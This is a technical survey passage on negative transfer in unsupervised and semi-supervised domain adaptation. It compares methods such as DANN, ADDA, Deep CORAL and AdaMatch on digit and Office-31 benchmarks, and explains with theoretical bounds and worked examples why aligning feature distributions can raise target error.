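They considered the usual benchmark domains too similar to bring out negative transfer, so they corrupted the source data. They distorted each SVHN image with probability 0.7, for example by rotating it, flipping it or adding salt-and-pepper noise. Independently, they replaced its label with a random one, also with probability 0.7.

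The table gives results for six neural methods, averaged over five runs. All six used the same small network, a modified LeNet. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Method | Accuracy with SVHN | Gap | Accuracy without SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 81.2% | −6.8 | 74.4% |
| DAN | 78.5% | −4.4 | 74.1% |
| Deep CORAL | 75.2% | −1.2 | 74.0% |
| PADA | 69.7% | +6.5 | 76.2% |
| DANN | 68.3% | +7.7 | 76.0% |
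| ADDA | 63.2% | +12.2 | 75.4% |

GTA adds a generator network that turns features back into images. DAN aligns the source and target averages of many nonlinear functions of the features. Cao and colleagues designed PADA for sources that include classes the target lacks.

ADDA and DANN suffered clear negative transfer. ADDA's gap of 12.2 points amounts to about 4,300 extra mistakes on 35,000 test images. Deep CORAL scored 1.2 points above its own baseline, which is probably best read as a tie. Wang and colleagues give no standard deviations for the digits, but those for DANN on office photographs with the same corruption rates range from about two to five points.

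The six methods' accuracies are within about two points of each other without the source but 18 points apart with it, so nearly all of the difference between the gaps comes from how each method uses the damaged photographs. Two older methods without a deep alignment loss also lost accuracy. TCA, which projects both domains into a common space, had a gap of +18.2, and KMM, which gives less weight to source images unlike the target, had a gap of +6.0.

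### How severe is this corruption?

At this rate, only 37% of the source labels remain correct, so about 46,000 photographs are mislabeled. Only 11% of the source images (0.3 × 0.37) are both undistorted and correctly labeled. No ordinary pair of digit datasets has labels that conflict this much.

The corruption is mild in another respect, because the errors are random. Among photographs of a 3, 37% still have the label 3, and each of the other nine labels occurs in 7%. The correct label is still about five times as common as any other, so a learner that estimated these proportions well would answer 3. Natural conditional shift can be worse in this respect because its errors can all favor the same wrong label, as with the European 1s that look like American 7s.

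The digit test has only this one setting, with no run that leaves SVHN undamaged or damages only its images or only its labels, so it can't show whether the images or the labels did the harm. The labels are the more likely cause. When Wang and colleagues left the labels intact in a test on two very similar sets of office photographs, DAN, DANN and GTA all did better with the source than without it, even though every source image was distorted.

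The baseline, in which the 30 labelled MNIST images take the source's place, is also weak, since its accuracy of 74% to 76% is low for MNIST even with so few labels. In *Learning by Association*, Haeusser, Mordvintsev and Cremers (2017) trained a small network on 100 labelled MNIST images and the remaining unlabelled ones, to 99.1% test accuracy. Berthelot and colleagues report an average of 97.2% over five digit datasets for their own method, AdaMatch, with five labels per class and no source. Even if AdaMatch scored 100% on the other four datasets, it must have reached at least 86% on MNIST, which is more than GTA's 81.2%, the best result with the source.

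These learners had 50 or 100 labels, compared with 30 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and AdaMatch used a larger network. Even so, GTA, DAN and Deep CORAL would probably all have done worse than a good target-only learner, although each has a favourable gap.

### The same pair with an undamaged source

Uncorrupted SVHN is a useful source for MNIST. Ganin and colleagues trained DANN on labelled SVHN images and unlabelled MNIST images, and accuracy rose from 54.9% for the source-only model to 73.9%. But Wang and colleagues' methods reached about the same accuracy with 30 MNIST labels and no SVHN images. The networks differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that training DANN on 73,000 labelled SVHN images helped about as much as training on 30 labelled MNIST images.

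Haeusser and colleagues got much better results from the same photographs. Their method uses an imaginary walker that starts at a labelled image, steps to an unlabelled image with similar features, and then steps back to a labelled one. The training loss is low when the walker returns to the class where it started. A second loss rewards visiting all unlabelled images equally often, so the network also learns from the difficult ones. For domain adaptation, they took labelled images from SVHN and unlabelled ones from MNIST.

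Their source-only model classified 81.4% of MNIST correctly, and adaptation raised accuracy to 99.5%. The same method did slightly worse when trained on MNIST alone, reaching 99.1% with 100 labels and 99.3% with 1,000, though the comparison isn't exact because those runs used a slightly smaller network. So unaltered SVHN data helps a good method, and the choice of method changes accuracy by about 25 points here.

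Rahman, Panda and Alam (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Auto-Encoder via Simultaneous Learning*, report results with three target labels per class and an undamaged source, which could show how much of ADDA's and DANN's loss came from the corruption. DANN scored 70.6%, ADDA 72.3% and CORAL 89.5%. Compared with Wang and colleagues' results, these scores would mean that the corruption lowered DANN's score by about two points, ADDA's by nine and CORAL's by fourteen. They would also put DANN below Wang and colleagues' target-only score of 76.0% even with a clean source. I would not rely much on this comparison, because the networks may differ, the table has no target-only baseline, and the averages it prints for CORAL and the new method don't match the figures in their rows.

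### The hard direction: MNIST to SVHN

The alignment methods fail on the reverse task, MNIST to SVHN, even without artificial corruption. Ganin and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, and it classified about 25% of SVHN digits correctly. About a fifth of the SVHN test digits are 1s, so always answering 1 would do almost as well. DANN did not improve on the network's result. Ganin and colleagues report this as a failure and say they knew of no unsupervised method that could make this adaptation.

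Ganin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the greater variety of SVHN. A network trained on SVHN's house numbers has seen many fonts, colours and backgrounds, so MNIST digits are a fairly easy special case. A network trained on MNIST has never had to separate a digit from its background. When they plotted the features of both datasets, the two domains were well separated in the MNIST-trained network and much more mixed in the SVHN-trained one.

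Their experiment with synthetic digits supports this explanation. They generated about 500,000 images of numbers from Windows fonts and varied position, orientation, colour and blur to imitate SVHN. A model trained only on these images reached 86.7% accuracy on SVHN, and DANN reached 91.1% with the same images as its source. SVHN is therefore not too hard a target if the source is varied enough.

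Choi and colleagues retrained ADDA on all six pairs of the three datasets, where the original paper had covered three.

| Source → target | Source-only model | ADDA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 43.1% | 68.9% | +25.8 |
| USPS → MNIST | 57.3% | 76.6% | +19.3 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 57.1% | 69.1% | +12.0 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 23.7% | 32.9% | +9.2 |
| SVHN → USPS | 59.7% | 60.6% | +0.9 |
| USPS → SVHN | 25.7% | 25.4% | −0.3 |

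ADDA gained most between the two handwritten datasets. Where it failed, it tended to predict one digit too often, which was 1 after adaptation from MNIST to SVHN and 2 from USPS to SVHN. Choi and colleagues converted SVHN to greyscale. Because of limited computing power, they trained every pair for the same number of epochs, so longer training might improve results on the pairs with SVHN. ADDA almost never did worse than the source-only model, but it compares much less favourably with a learner that has a few SVHN labels.

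| Training data | Method | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST labels, unlabelled SVHN | DANN (Ganin and colleagues) | about 25% |
| MNIST labels, unlabelled SVHN | ADDA (Choi and colleagues) | 32.9% |
| 100 SVHN labels | plain classifier (Haeusser and colleagues) | 44.4% |
| 100 SVHN labels, unlabelled SVHN | learning by association (Haeusser and colleagues) | 76.8% |
| 40 SVHN labels, unlabelled SVHN | FixMatch (Sohn and colleagues) | about 96% |
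| MNIST labels, 10 SVHN labels, unlabelled SVHN | MCD (Berthelot and colleagues) | 12.2% |
| MNIST labels, 10 SVHN labels, unlabelled SVHN | FixMatch+ (Berthelot and colleagues) | 54.5% |
| MNIST labels, 10 SVHN labels, unlabelled SVHN | AdaMatch (Berthelot and colleagues) | 96.7% |

Even a plain classifier trained on ten labelled house numbers per class, with no unlabelled images, beat DANN and ADDA trained with all of MNIST. FixMatch with four labels per class scored about 60 points higher than ADDA.

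Choi and colleagues used a small LeNet, while FixMatch and AdaMatch were run on a 28-layer residual network. But network size can't explain the difference in results, because MCD got 12.2% on the same 28-layer network as AdaMatch, while Haeusser and colleagues reached 76.8% with a small convolutional network.

Target-only learning also does poorly when there are very few labels. With two labels per class, Haeusser and colleagues' method reached only about 18% accuracy on SVHN, and adding unlabelled images did not help. A source is most valuable when labels are this scarce. With MNIST as the source and one target label per class, AdaMatch did as well as FixMatch did with four labels per class and no source.

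AdaMatch also at least partly solved adaptation from MNIST to SVHN, which Ganin and colleagues had thought no unsupervised method could do. Without any target labels, it averaged 97.8% accuracy over all 20 ordered pairs of five digit datasets. To reach that average, it must have scored at least 55% from MNIST to SVHN, even if it was perfect on the other 19 pairs. That is more than twice the accuracy of the source-only model, and the real figure was probably much higher. AdaMatch extends FixMatch with corrections for the difference between domains, such as a confidence threshold that falls when the model is less confident on labelled images, and it uses no discriminator.

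### One network, with and without a source

The comparisons so far combine results from different papers, but Berthelot and colleagues compared five algorithms on the same network. Their digit datasets are the three above, the synthetic numbers, and MNIST-M, which blends MNIST digits with photographs. The table gives the negative transfer gaps, calculated from their averages.

| Algorithm | 1 label per class | 5 labels | 10 labels | 25 labels |
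|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | −29.8 | −16.9 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| MCD | −39.1 | −25.7 | −2.2 | +3.1 |
| NoisyStudent | −29.5 | −7.9 | +4.1 | +11.6 |
| FixMatch+ | −30.5 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| AdaMatch | −29.3 | −0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

With one label per class, a source raised every algorithm's accuracy by about 30 points or more. With five, it added almost nothing for the two strongest algorithms because they were already above 94% without it, so the question from that point on is whether a source lowers accuracy.

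Adding source data damaged NoisyStudent the most. This method trains a teacher model on the labelled images, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then trains a student model on both. With 25 labels per class, its accuracy averaged 92.1% without source data and 80.5% with it. Half of the labelled images in every batch came from the source, which probably made the teacher worse at labelling target images and caused the student to learn the teacher's mistakes. This 11.6-point gap is about as large as ADDA's in the corrupted test, even though the data here was not corrupted.

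The damage varies widely between dataset pairs, which the averages don't show. With 25 labels per class and no source, MCD averaged 93.0% over the five datasets, so its five accuracies add up to 465. Even if it scored 100% on the other four, it must have reached at least 65% on SVHN. When Berthelot and colleagues added MNIST-M as a source, MCD's accuracy on SVHN was 23.7%. The gap for this pair is therefore at least +41 points, by far the largest in any of these digit experiments.

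A less extreme estimate of the baseline is probably more accurate. If MCD did as well on the other four datasets without a source as it did with one, its target-only accuracy on SVHN was about 79%. Adaptation would then have done worse than target-only training by about 55 points with MNIST-M as the source, 14 with MNIST and 2 with USPS. It would have done better, by about 8 points, only with the synthetic numbers, which Ganin and colleagues had designed to look like SVHN.

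The same arithmetic shows a loss in accuracy even for AdaMatch. With 25 labels per class, it averaged 97.6% without a source, so it must have reached at least 88% on SVHN, but it got 83.8% with USPS as the source. The same pair reached 96.6% with one label per class, and it is hard to see why more target labels should make a source more harmful. An unlucky training run is a plausible explanation, because Berthelot and colleagues give a single accuracy for each pair. MCD's failure with MNIST-M is more systematic, because its accuracy on SVHN was also below 14% with one, five and ten labels per class.

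### When unlabelled target images are scarce

In all of these experiments the methods had thousands of unlabelled target images. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests methods with only 100 or 10 per class and no target labels for training. It uses three pairs, none with SVHN as the target. The table shows target accuracy, with the number of unlabelled images per class in the column headings.

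| Method | SVHN → MNIST, 100 | SVHN → MNIST, 10 | MNIST → USPS, 100 | MNIST → USPS, 10 | USPS → MNIST, 100 | USPS → MNIST, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 59.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| DANN | 66.0% | 61.2% | 82.0% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 51.1% |
| CDAN | 63.4% | 56.9% | 80.8% | 62.0% | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| DAN | 50.0% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 57.6% | 32.1% |
| CORAL | 75.4% | 63.6% | 90.4% | 85.4% | 75.9% | 64.7% |
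| MCD | 79.1% | 61.3% | 89.3% | 84.5% | 96.1% | 85.9% |
| Robust method with STAR | 94.4% | 91.3% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 97.3% | 93.0% |

CDAN is a variant of DANN whose discriminator also receives the class predictions. The last row is Kim and colleagues' method, which trains several classifiers on random parts of the source, here using an existing adaptation method called STAR. It then trains a final classifier to do well under the worst-case mixture of those classifiers' predictions.

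Kim and colleagues tested seven existing methods on the three pairs, for 21 comparisons with the source-only model. Adaptation made the model worse in eight of them with ten images per class and in four with 100, once by only a tenth of a point. Some of these losses are within the noise, since the source-only model's accuracy from USPS to MNIST has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, but DAN's fall to 32.1% on that pair is too large to be noise.

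On SVHN → MNIST, DANN helps less when there is less target data. In Ganin and colleagues' experiment with the full dataset, it gained 19 points over the source-only model. Kim and colleagues used a network of the same design and found a gain of about six points with 100 images per class and less than two with ten. An alignment loss compares the source and target distributions, and ten images per class, or 100 in total, are a poor sample of the target distribution.

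The ranking of methods in one experiment is also a poor guide to their ranking in another. DAN was second best in Wang and colleagues' test but is the worst method here. CORAL is more consistent, since it stayed level with its baseline under heavy corruption, and here it beat the source-only model in all six columns.

Kim and colleagues tuned every method using ten labelled target images per class. These 100 labels could have trained a target-only learner, but the paper doesn't include one. Their own method did nearly as well when tuned without target labels, with 92.9% and 85.1% on SVHN → MNIST.

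### Raising the shift in steps

Each experiment above keeps the distance between the domains fixed. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, varied it by adding Gaussian noise to MNIST at ten increasing strengths. The noise's standard deviation rises by 0.08 at each step, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They trained on clean digits and on the weakest noise, and tested at all strengths. They used no target data in training, so the experiment measures how useful a source is before any adaptation.

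Accuracy collapsed within a few steps. A small network with ordinary training scored 77.8% at the fourth step, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. ResNet-50, a much larger network, only delayed the fall, scoring 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8% at the same steps. These figures are for the models that did best at the fourth step, so the decline is somewhat steeper than it would be for models picked at random.

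Li and colleagues also trained models with more than 20 methods designed to generalise to unseen domains, including versions of CORAL and DANN. Some helped, but the effect depended on the network. VREx, for example, raised the small network's accuracy at the fifth step from 47.7% to 74.3% but lowered ResNet-50's from 84.0% to 32.1%.

If a source's value can fall by 30 points in one step, the gap measured at one distance is a poor predictor of the gap at the next. This also limits what we can conclude from Wang and colleagues' single setting. Their corruption rate sets how many source images are distorted, while Li and colleagues' steps set how strongly every test image is distorted, so the two scales can't be converted into each other.

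Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on clean digits together with strongly shifted ones. Models that could read very noisy digits could generally read mildly noisy ones too. But models trained on upright digits and digits rotated by 80 degrees did worse on slightly rotated digits than models trained on upright digits alone. This is close to negative transfer, since data from a distant domain lowered accuracy on a nearby one. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause, however, because Li and colleagues divided a fixed 60,000 training images between the domains, so adding the rotated digits halved the number of upright ones.

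## Why can aligning two domains make the target classifier worse?

ADDA scored 12 points lower on MNIST with the corrupted SVHN photographs than without them, even though alignment is meant to make source labels useful on the target. The theory behind these methods helps explain such losses. It limits the target error by three quantities, and alignment reduces one of them but can increase another that nobody can measure without target labels.

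### The bound behind alignment

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, start from a version of the theorem by Ben-David and co-workers that inspired DANN. It holds for every classifier h in a chosen family 𝓗. Without a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \beta, \qquad \beta = \min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[R_S(h') + R_T(h')\big]$$

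As before, β is the lowest joint error, and the risks R_S and R_T are error rates here. Half of the divergence d_𝓗Δ𝓗 is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. If two digit classifiers disagree on 5% of the post office's photographs and 30% of its scans, half the divergence is at least 0.25. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate this term.

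To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If h misclassifies a target image, either h* does too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. This rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

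Training can lower the first two terms, but β remains unknown without target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 sets of learning bounds and marks about two thirds of them as also containing a term that cannot be estimated.

The divergence and β are also linked. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) applies the bound to a network after its feature extractor is fixed. This leaves only the classifiers that use those features, a subset of those the whole network could represent. The largest difference in disagreement, and so the divergence, can only fall or stay the same because there are fewer pairs of classifiers to compare, while β can only rise or stay the same because there are fewer candidates for the best joint classifier. A feature extractor that makes the domains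 look alike may therefore also raise β, and the increase will not appear in the training loss.

### Perfect alignment with a joint error of 1

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which β rises from 0 to its worst useful value. Each input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The correct labels are

$$f_S(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -\tfrac12 \\ 1 & x > -\tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad f_T(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x < \tfrac32 \\ 0 & x \ge \tfrac32 \end{cases}$$

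The classifier that outputs 1 for every x between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 everywhere else classifies every point in both domains correctly, so the joint error of the best classifier is 0.

Now suppose a feature extractor adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. The source moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and the target from (1, 2) to (0, 1), so the two feature distributions are identical and no discriminator could do better than guess. The table shows where this map sends four inputs.

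| Input | Domain | Correct label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | source | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | target | 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | source | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 | target | 0 | 0.7 |

At the feature value 0.2, the source label is 0 and the target label is 1. At 0.7 the labels are reversed, and the two domains disagree at every other point between 0 and 1 as well. Any prediction is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so one that makes no errors on the source gets every target example wrong.

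Without alignment, a learner that put a threshold at −1/2 would predict 1 for the whole target and be 50% accurate. Alignment reduces that accuracy to 0%. The theorem still holds, but because the source error and the divergence are 0 and β is 1, it only bounds the target error by 1, and no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

Alignment would have worked if the feature extractor had added 1 to the source inputs but replaced each target input x with 2 − x. Both domains would again fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, but the label would be 1 above 1/2 in both. The alignment loss and the source error are zero for both this map and the harmful one, so an unsupervised method could learn either. A few target labels would favor the map that works, because no classifier can fit both the source and target labels under the harmful one.

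Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of the bound in which the third term is the average difference between the correct labelling rules of the two domains. This term is zero under covariate shift, so matching the distributions and keeping the source error low would then be enough to keep the target error low. But covariate shift has to hold in the space where the distributions are matched. The example is consistent with covariate shift before the map, because no input value occurs in both domains, but after the map the two labelling rules disagree everywhere.

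### Unequal class proportions force errors

In that example both domains have equal numbers of 0s and 1s. If the proportions differ, perfect alignment makes errors unavoidable, whichever map the network finds. Zhao and colleagues prove the following lower bound for two classes:

$$R_S + R_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(P_S(Y),P_T(Y)\big) - d_{JS}\big(P_S(f),P_T(f)\big)\Big)^2$$

The result applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. The distance used is d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average.

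The distance between the true label distributions of the source and target is at most the sum of three distances: between the true and predicted labels on the source, between the predictions on the two domains, and between the predicted and true labels on the target. The first and third are each at most the square root of the error in that domain. The second is at most the distance between the source and target features, because applying a classifier to the features can't make the domains easier to tell apart. So if the label distributions are far apart and the features are close, the square roots of the two errors must add up to at least the difference between those distances.

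Take a source with two classes split 50/50 and a target split 90/10. The midpoint is 70/30. With logarithms to base 2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the midpoint is 0.126 for the source and 0.168 for the target. Under perfect alignment the distance between the features is zero, so

$$R_S + R_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\,(0.126 + 0.168) \;\approx\; 0.073$$

The paper uses base-2 logarithms, because Zhao and colleagues let the divergence range from 0 to 1. Natural logarithms would give a weaker bound of 0.051.

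The 7% lower bound on the joint error is very loose in this case. Suppose the post office has 1,000 photographs, of which 500 show a 1 and 500 show a 7, and 1,000 scans, of which 900 show a 1 and 100 show a 7. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must answer "1" equally often in both. A classifier that reads every photograph correctly answers "1" for 500 photographs, and therefore for 500 scans. It then misreads at least 400 of the 900 scanned 1s as 7s, so its target error is at least 40%. Answering "1" more often helps with the scans but causes the same number of new mistakes on the photographs, so the joint error is never below 40%. The proof by Zhao and colleagues contains the inequality needed for this result, but they then switch to Jensen–Shannon distances, which makes the bound much weaker.

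The lower bound also holds when each domain has its own encoder, so it applies to ADDA. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes and to CDAN. Alignment can still fail when both domains have the same class proportions. In the one-dimensional example, the lower bound is 0 but the true joint error is 1.

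### MNIST and USPS with unequal digits

Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*, tested DANN on 45 tasks, one for every pair of digits, with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target. For each pair, they kept all the MNIST images of the higher digit but only 30%, 20% or 10% of those of the lower digit, and left USPS unchanged. The table shows averages over the 45 pairs.

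| | All images | 30% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only network, target accuracy | 84.9% | 83.4% | 72.8% | 53.6% |
| DANN, target accuracy | 86.7% | 78.1% | 64.2% | 47.3% |
| DANN, source accuracy | 98.8% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| DANN, discriminator accuracy | 50.6% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Nearest neighbour on DANN's features | not run | 77.9% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
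| Source-only linear model, target accuracy | 83.8% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 75.4% |

DANN met its training criteria every time, classifying at least 95% of the source correctly while its discriminator did no better than chance. It beat the source-only network by about two points when the classes were balanced, but trailed it by five to nine points when they were unequal. At the most extreme setting, its accuracy was slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common digits.

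The counting argument predicts roughly this. When 10% of the lower digit remains, that digit makes up 9% of the source. If it makes up half the target, perfect alignment with a perfect source classifier leaves at most 59% of the target correct. The limit rises to about 67% when 20% is kept and 73% when 30% is kept. DANN's 78.1% with 30% kept is above the limit, so its alignment can't have been perfect, although the discriminator failed to find a difference between the domains.

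Imani and colleagues attribute the drop to features that place one digit of the source near the other digit of the target. They tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each target image the label of the source image with the most similar features. As they expected, its accuracy falls as the imbalance grows. But at 10% it is still 22 points more accurate than DANN's classifier on the same features, so mixed-up features can explain only part of the failure.

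Much of the loss occurs even without alignment. The source-only network fell by 31 points between the first and last columns, and DANN fell by 39. A network that rarely sees one digit learns to avoid predicting it, whether or not its features are aligned. The linear model without adaptation lost only eight points, so the choice of network mattered more here than the choice to align.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues isolated the effect of alignment more cleanly. They used all ten digits, adapted between MNIST and USPS in both directions, and kept only 30% of the source images for half of the digits. DANN's average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 83.2%, while the source-only model's fell from 77.2% to 75.7%. When they weighted the source images to match the target's true class proportions in the alignment loss alone, DANN's accuracy rose to 94.4%. Using the same weights in the classification loss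 alone raised it only to 84.5%. Nearly all of the ten-point loss therefore came from aligning domains with different class proportions.

DANN still beat the source-only model by about eight points in this test, despite the imbalance. The comparison favors DANN, though, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy at any point in training, and DANN's accuracy declined after a few epochs. They found that classes with too many target images collapsed onto classes with too few, as the scanned 1s do in the post office example.

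### Source examples with no target counterpart

A source can also contain examples with no counterpart in the target. Suppose a fifth of the post office's photographs show house numbers so faded that the labeller had to guess, while every scan is legible. Perfect alignment would then require a fifth of the scans to have the same features as the faded photographs.

Wang and colleagues derive the damage in general form. Take a source image x_s whose label probabilities differ from those of every target image. Because the feature distributions match, some target image x′ has the same features as x_s. The classifier has learned the source label for these features, so

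$$P(Y\mid F(x')) = P(Y\mid F(x_s)) = P_S(Y\mid x_s) \neq P_T(Y\mid x')$$

and its prediction for x′ is wrong. The harm does not stop at the useless photograph, because it spreads to a perfectly good scan.

An experiment on Office-31, a benchmark of 4,652 pictures of 31 kinds of office objects, supports the argument. The benchmark has three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam pictures, and pictures from a digital SLR camera. With Amazon as the source and the SLR pictures as the target, Wang and colleagues corrupted 30% or 70% of the source images and labels and gave DANN 10% or 30% of the target labels. Averaged over the four combinations, DANN reached 61.7% accuracy with the source and 65.2% without it. When they deleted every corrupted source example by hand, DANN reached 78.7%, so using the source now improved accuracy by 13.5 points instead of lowering it by 3.5.

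DANN cannot identify these examples itself. In a similar test with the webcam pictures as the target, the discriminator's outputs for the source images all clustered around 0.5, and the averages for corrupted and uncorrupted images were about the same. Successful alignment produces this result because the feature extractor is trained to remove whatever would distinguish a useless source image from a target image. The corrupted examples were artificial, however, and in a natural dataset nobody has a list of the bad ones to delete.

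### Source classes that are missing from the target

Missing classes are an extreme form of label shift. Suppose an Office-31 target domain lacks six of the source's 31 classes, and each domain's images are spread evenly over its classes. Then 6/31, or about 19%, of the source images belong to classes the target lacks. Under perfect alignment, a classifier that labels every source image correctly must also assign about 19% of the target images to those six classes, and all of those labels are wrong.

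Johansson and colleagues ran a version of this test in which both domains were MNIST, and the only difference was that they removed more and more of the ten digits from the target. A model trained only on the source labels needs no adaptation here, because every target image resembles labeled images it has seen. DANN still got steadily worse as digits were removed. When the target was MNIST-M, which blends the digits with photographs, DANN helped while few digits were missing but eventually did no better than the source-only model.

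They then froze DANN's feature extractor and retrained only the final classifier on the target labels. The resulting network did almost as well as one trained entirely on the target. The features still separated the target's digits, so the alignment had not destroyed the information needed to classify them. Instead, the target features were matched to the wrong source labels, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, where the target classes are perfectly separable but the source rule reverses them. This is encouraging for semi-supervised adaptation, because target labels could correct such a mismatch. The experiment doesn't show how few labels would be enough, because it used the target labels freely to find the best possible result.

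Alignment can also match the wrong classes even when both domains contain the same classes in equal proportions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, give the example of source cats aligned with target dogs. A single discriminator is trained only to distinguish source images from target images, so it does not penalize this mismatch. Pei and colleagues replaced it with one discriminator per class, and weighted each image's contribution to a discriminator by the model's predicted probability for that class. On the six standard Office-31 tasks, where both domains have the same classes, average accuracy was 76.1% for a source-only ResNet, 82.2% with one discriminator and 85.2% with one per class.

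These results suggest that swapped classes reduce accuracy somewhat even on ordinary benchmarks, but ordinary alignment still gained six points over no alignment. The improvement from per-class discriminators also depends on the model's guesses for target images, so it should be smallest when the model often confuses the classes. If the model already takes most target dogs for cats, the cat discriminator will align them with source cats.

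### Features that discard what the target needs

A feature extractor usually discards information. Alignment is meant to discard information such as background colour, which is useless for reading digits but makes photographs easy to distinguish from scans. This can make the target classifier worse when the discarded information matters more for classifying target data than source data.

Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with two input variables, and the same thing happens in an example with digits. Suppose the post office wants to separate 3s from 8s, and each image has a shape and a light or dark background. In the photographs, every 3 is on a light background and every 8 is on a dark one. In the scans, the backgrounds are reversed. Half of the images in each domain are 3s. Now suppose the network can keep only one of the two variables, shape or background.

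Suppose a network is trained on labelled photographs and aligned with unlabelled scans. If it keeps only the shape in each image, it classifies both domains perfectly. If it keeps only the background, it classifies every photograph correctly but every scan wrongly. Light and dark backgrounds are equally common in both domains, so either network has a source error of zero and an alignment loss of zero, and no number of unlabelled scans could show which is better. This happens even though the relation between images and labels is the same in both domains and a feature that works for both exists. Johansson and colleagues conclude that these favourable conditions are not enough for any unsupervised method, unless the domains overlap or the developer can make some further assumption.

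A source-only model might also rely on the background, so alignment does not cause the failure in this example. Alignment can cause a failure when the useful variable is distributed differently in the two domains. If 90% of the scans were 3s, the mix of shapes would differ between the scans and the photographs, and a network could reduce its alignment loss by giving less weight to shape.

The loss of information also explains how covariate shift can hold for images but fail for features. Suppose a feature extractor maps clean 3s and smudged 8s to the same point. The probability of each label at that point then depends on how common the two kinds of image are. If clean 3s are nine times as common as smudged 8s among the source photographs, and the ratio is reversed among the target scans, the correct label at that point is "3" with 90% probability in the source and "8" with 90% probability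 in the target, even though every image keeps its label. A feature extractor that allowed the image to be recovered from its features would keep the two kinds apart.

Johansson and colleagues prove a bound that contains this loss explicitly:

$$R_T \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(f)\,\ell\big] + M\,d_{\text{supp}} + \eta$$

The first term is the source loss, with each example weighted by how much more common its features are in the target. The weight is 1 where the source density is below some small value ε. In the second term, M is the largest possible loss, and d_supp is the extra probability that the target has in regions where the source density is below ε. The last term, η, measures how much more the information lost by the features hurts prediction on the target than on the source. It is zero for invertible features, and like β it can't be computed without target labels.

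The second term is much less demanding than alignment because it requires the source only to cover the target, not to match it. In the 50/50 and 90/10 case, the photographs include plenty of 1s and 7s, so d_supp can be zero while the two distributions are far apart. Weighting each photographed 1 by 1.8 and each 7 by 0.2 then gives the proportions of the scans without moving any scan to the wrong class. Johansson and colleagues also plot a case in which a common measure of distance between distributions is smaller for a target that lies partly outside the source than for one that the source covers completely, so minimising this distance would favour the harder problem.

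### Why closer matching can hurt more

If alignment forces errors, a method that aligns less completely should force fewer of them, and the lower bound behaves this way. In the 50/50 and 90/10 case, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions is 0.38. The bound is zero when the feature distributions are at least that far apart, and it rises to 0.073 as the distance between them shrinks to zero.

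Deep CORAL can sometimes align domains with different class proportions without causing the errors that DANN would. Suppose a single feature is −1 for photographed 1s and +1 for photographed 7s. With equal proportions, its variance is 1. If 90% of the scans are 1s, the network can place them at −1 and the scanned 7s at about 2.33, which also gives a variance of 1. Deep CORAL's loss is then zero, and every scan is on the correct side of the boundary at 0. DANN's discriminator could still distinguish the domains, because 90% of the scans but only half the photographs lie at −1. The network can only prevent this by moving scanned 1s across the boundary. CORAL's crude measure of similarity is a weakness when the domains do correspond, but here it avoids those errors.

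The experimental results fit this account, though not perfectly. Over Wang and colleagues' eight tasks with heavily corrupted sources, the average gap was 0.0 for Deep CORAL and +0.1 for DAN, which match chosen statistics of the features. It was +3.0 for DANN and +4.4 for ADDA, which use a discriminator. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial methods make negative transfer worse because they match the domains better, and that ADDA's separate encoders make it even more capable of matching them. But they did not measure how closely each method aligned the domains, and GTA, which is also adversarial, had the best gap, at −2.7.

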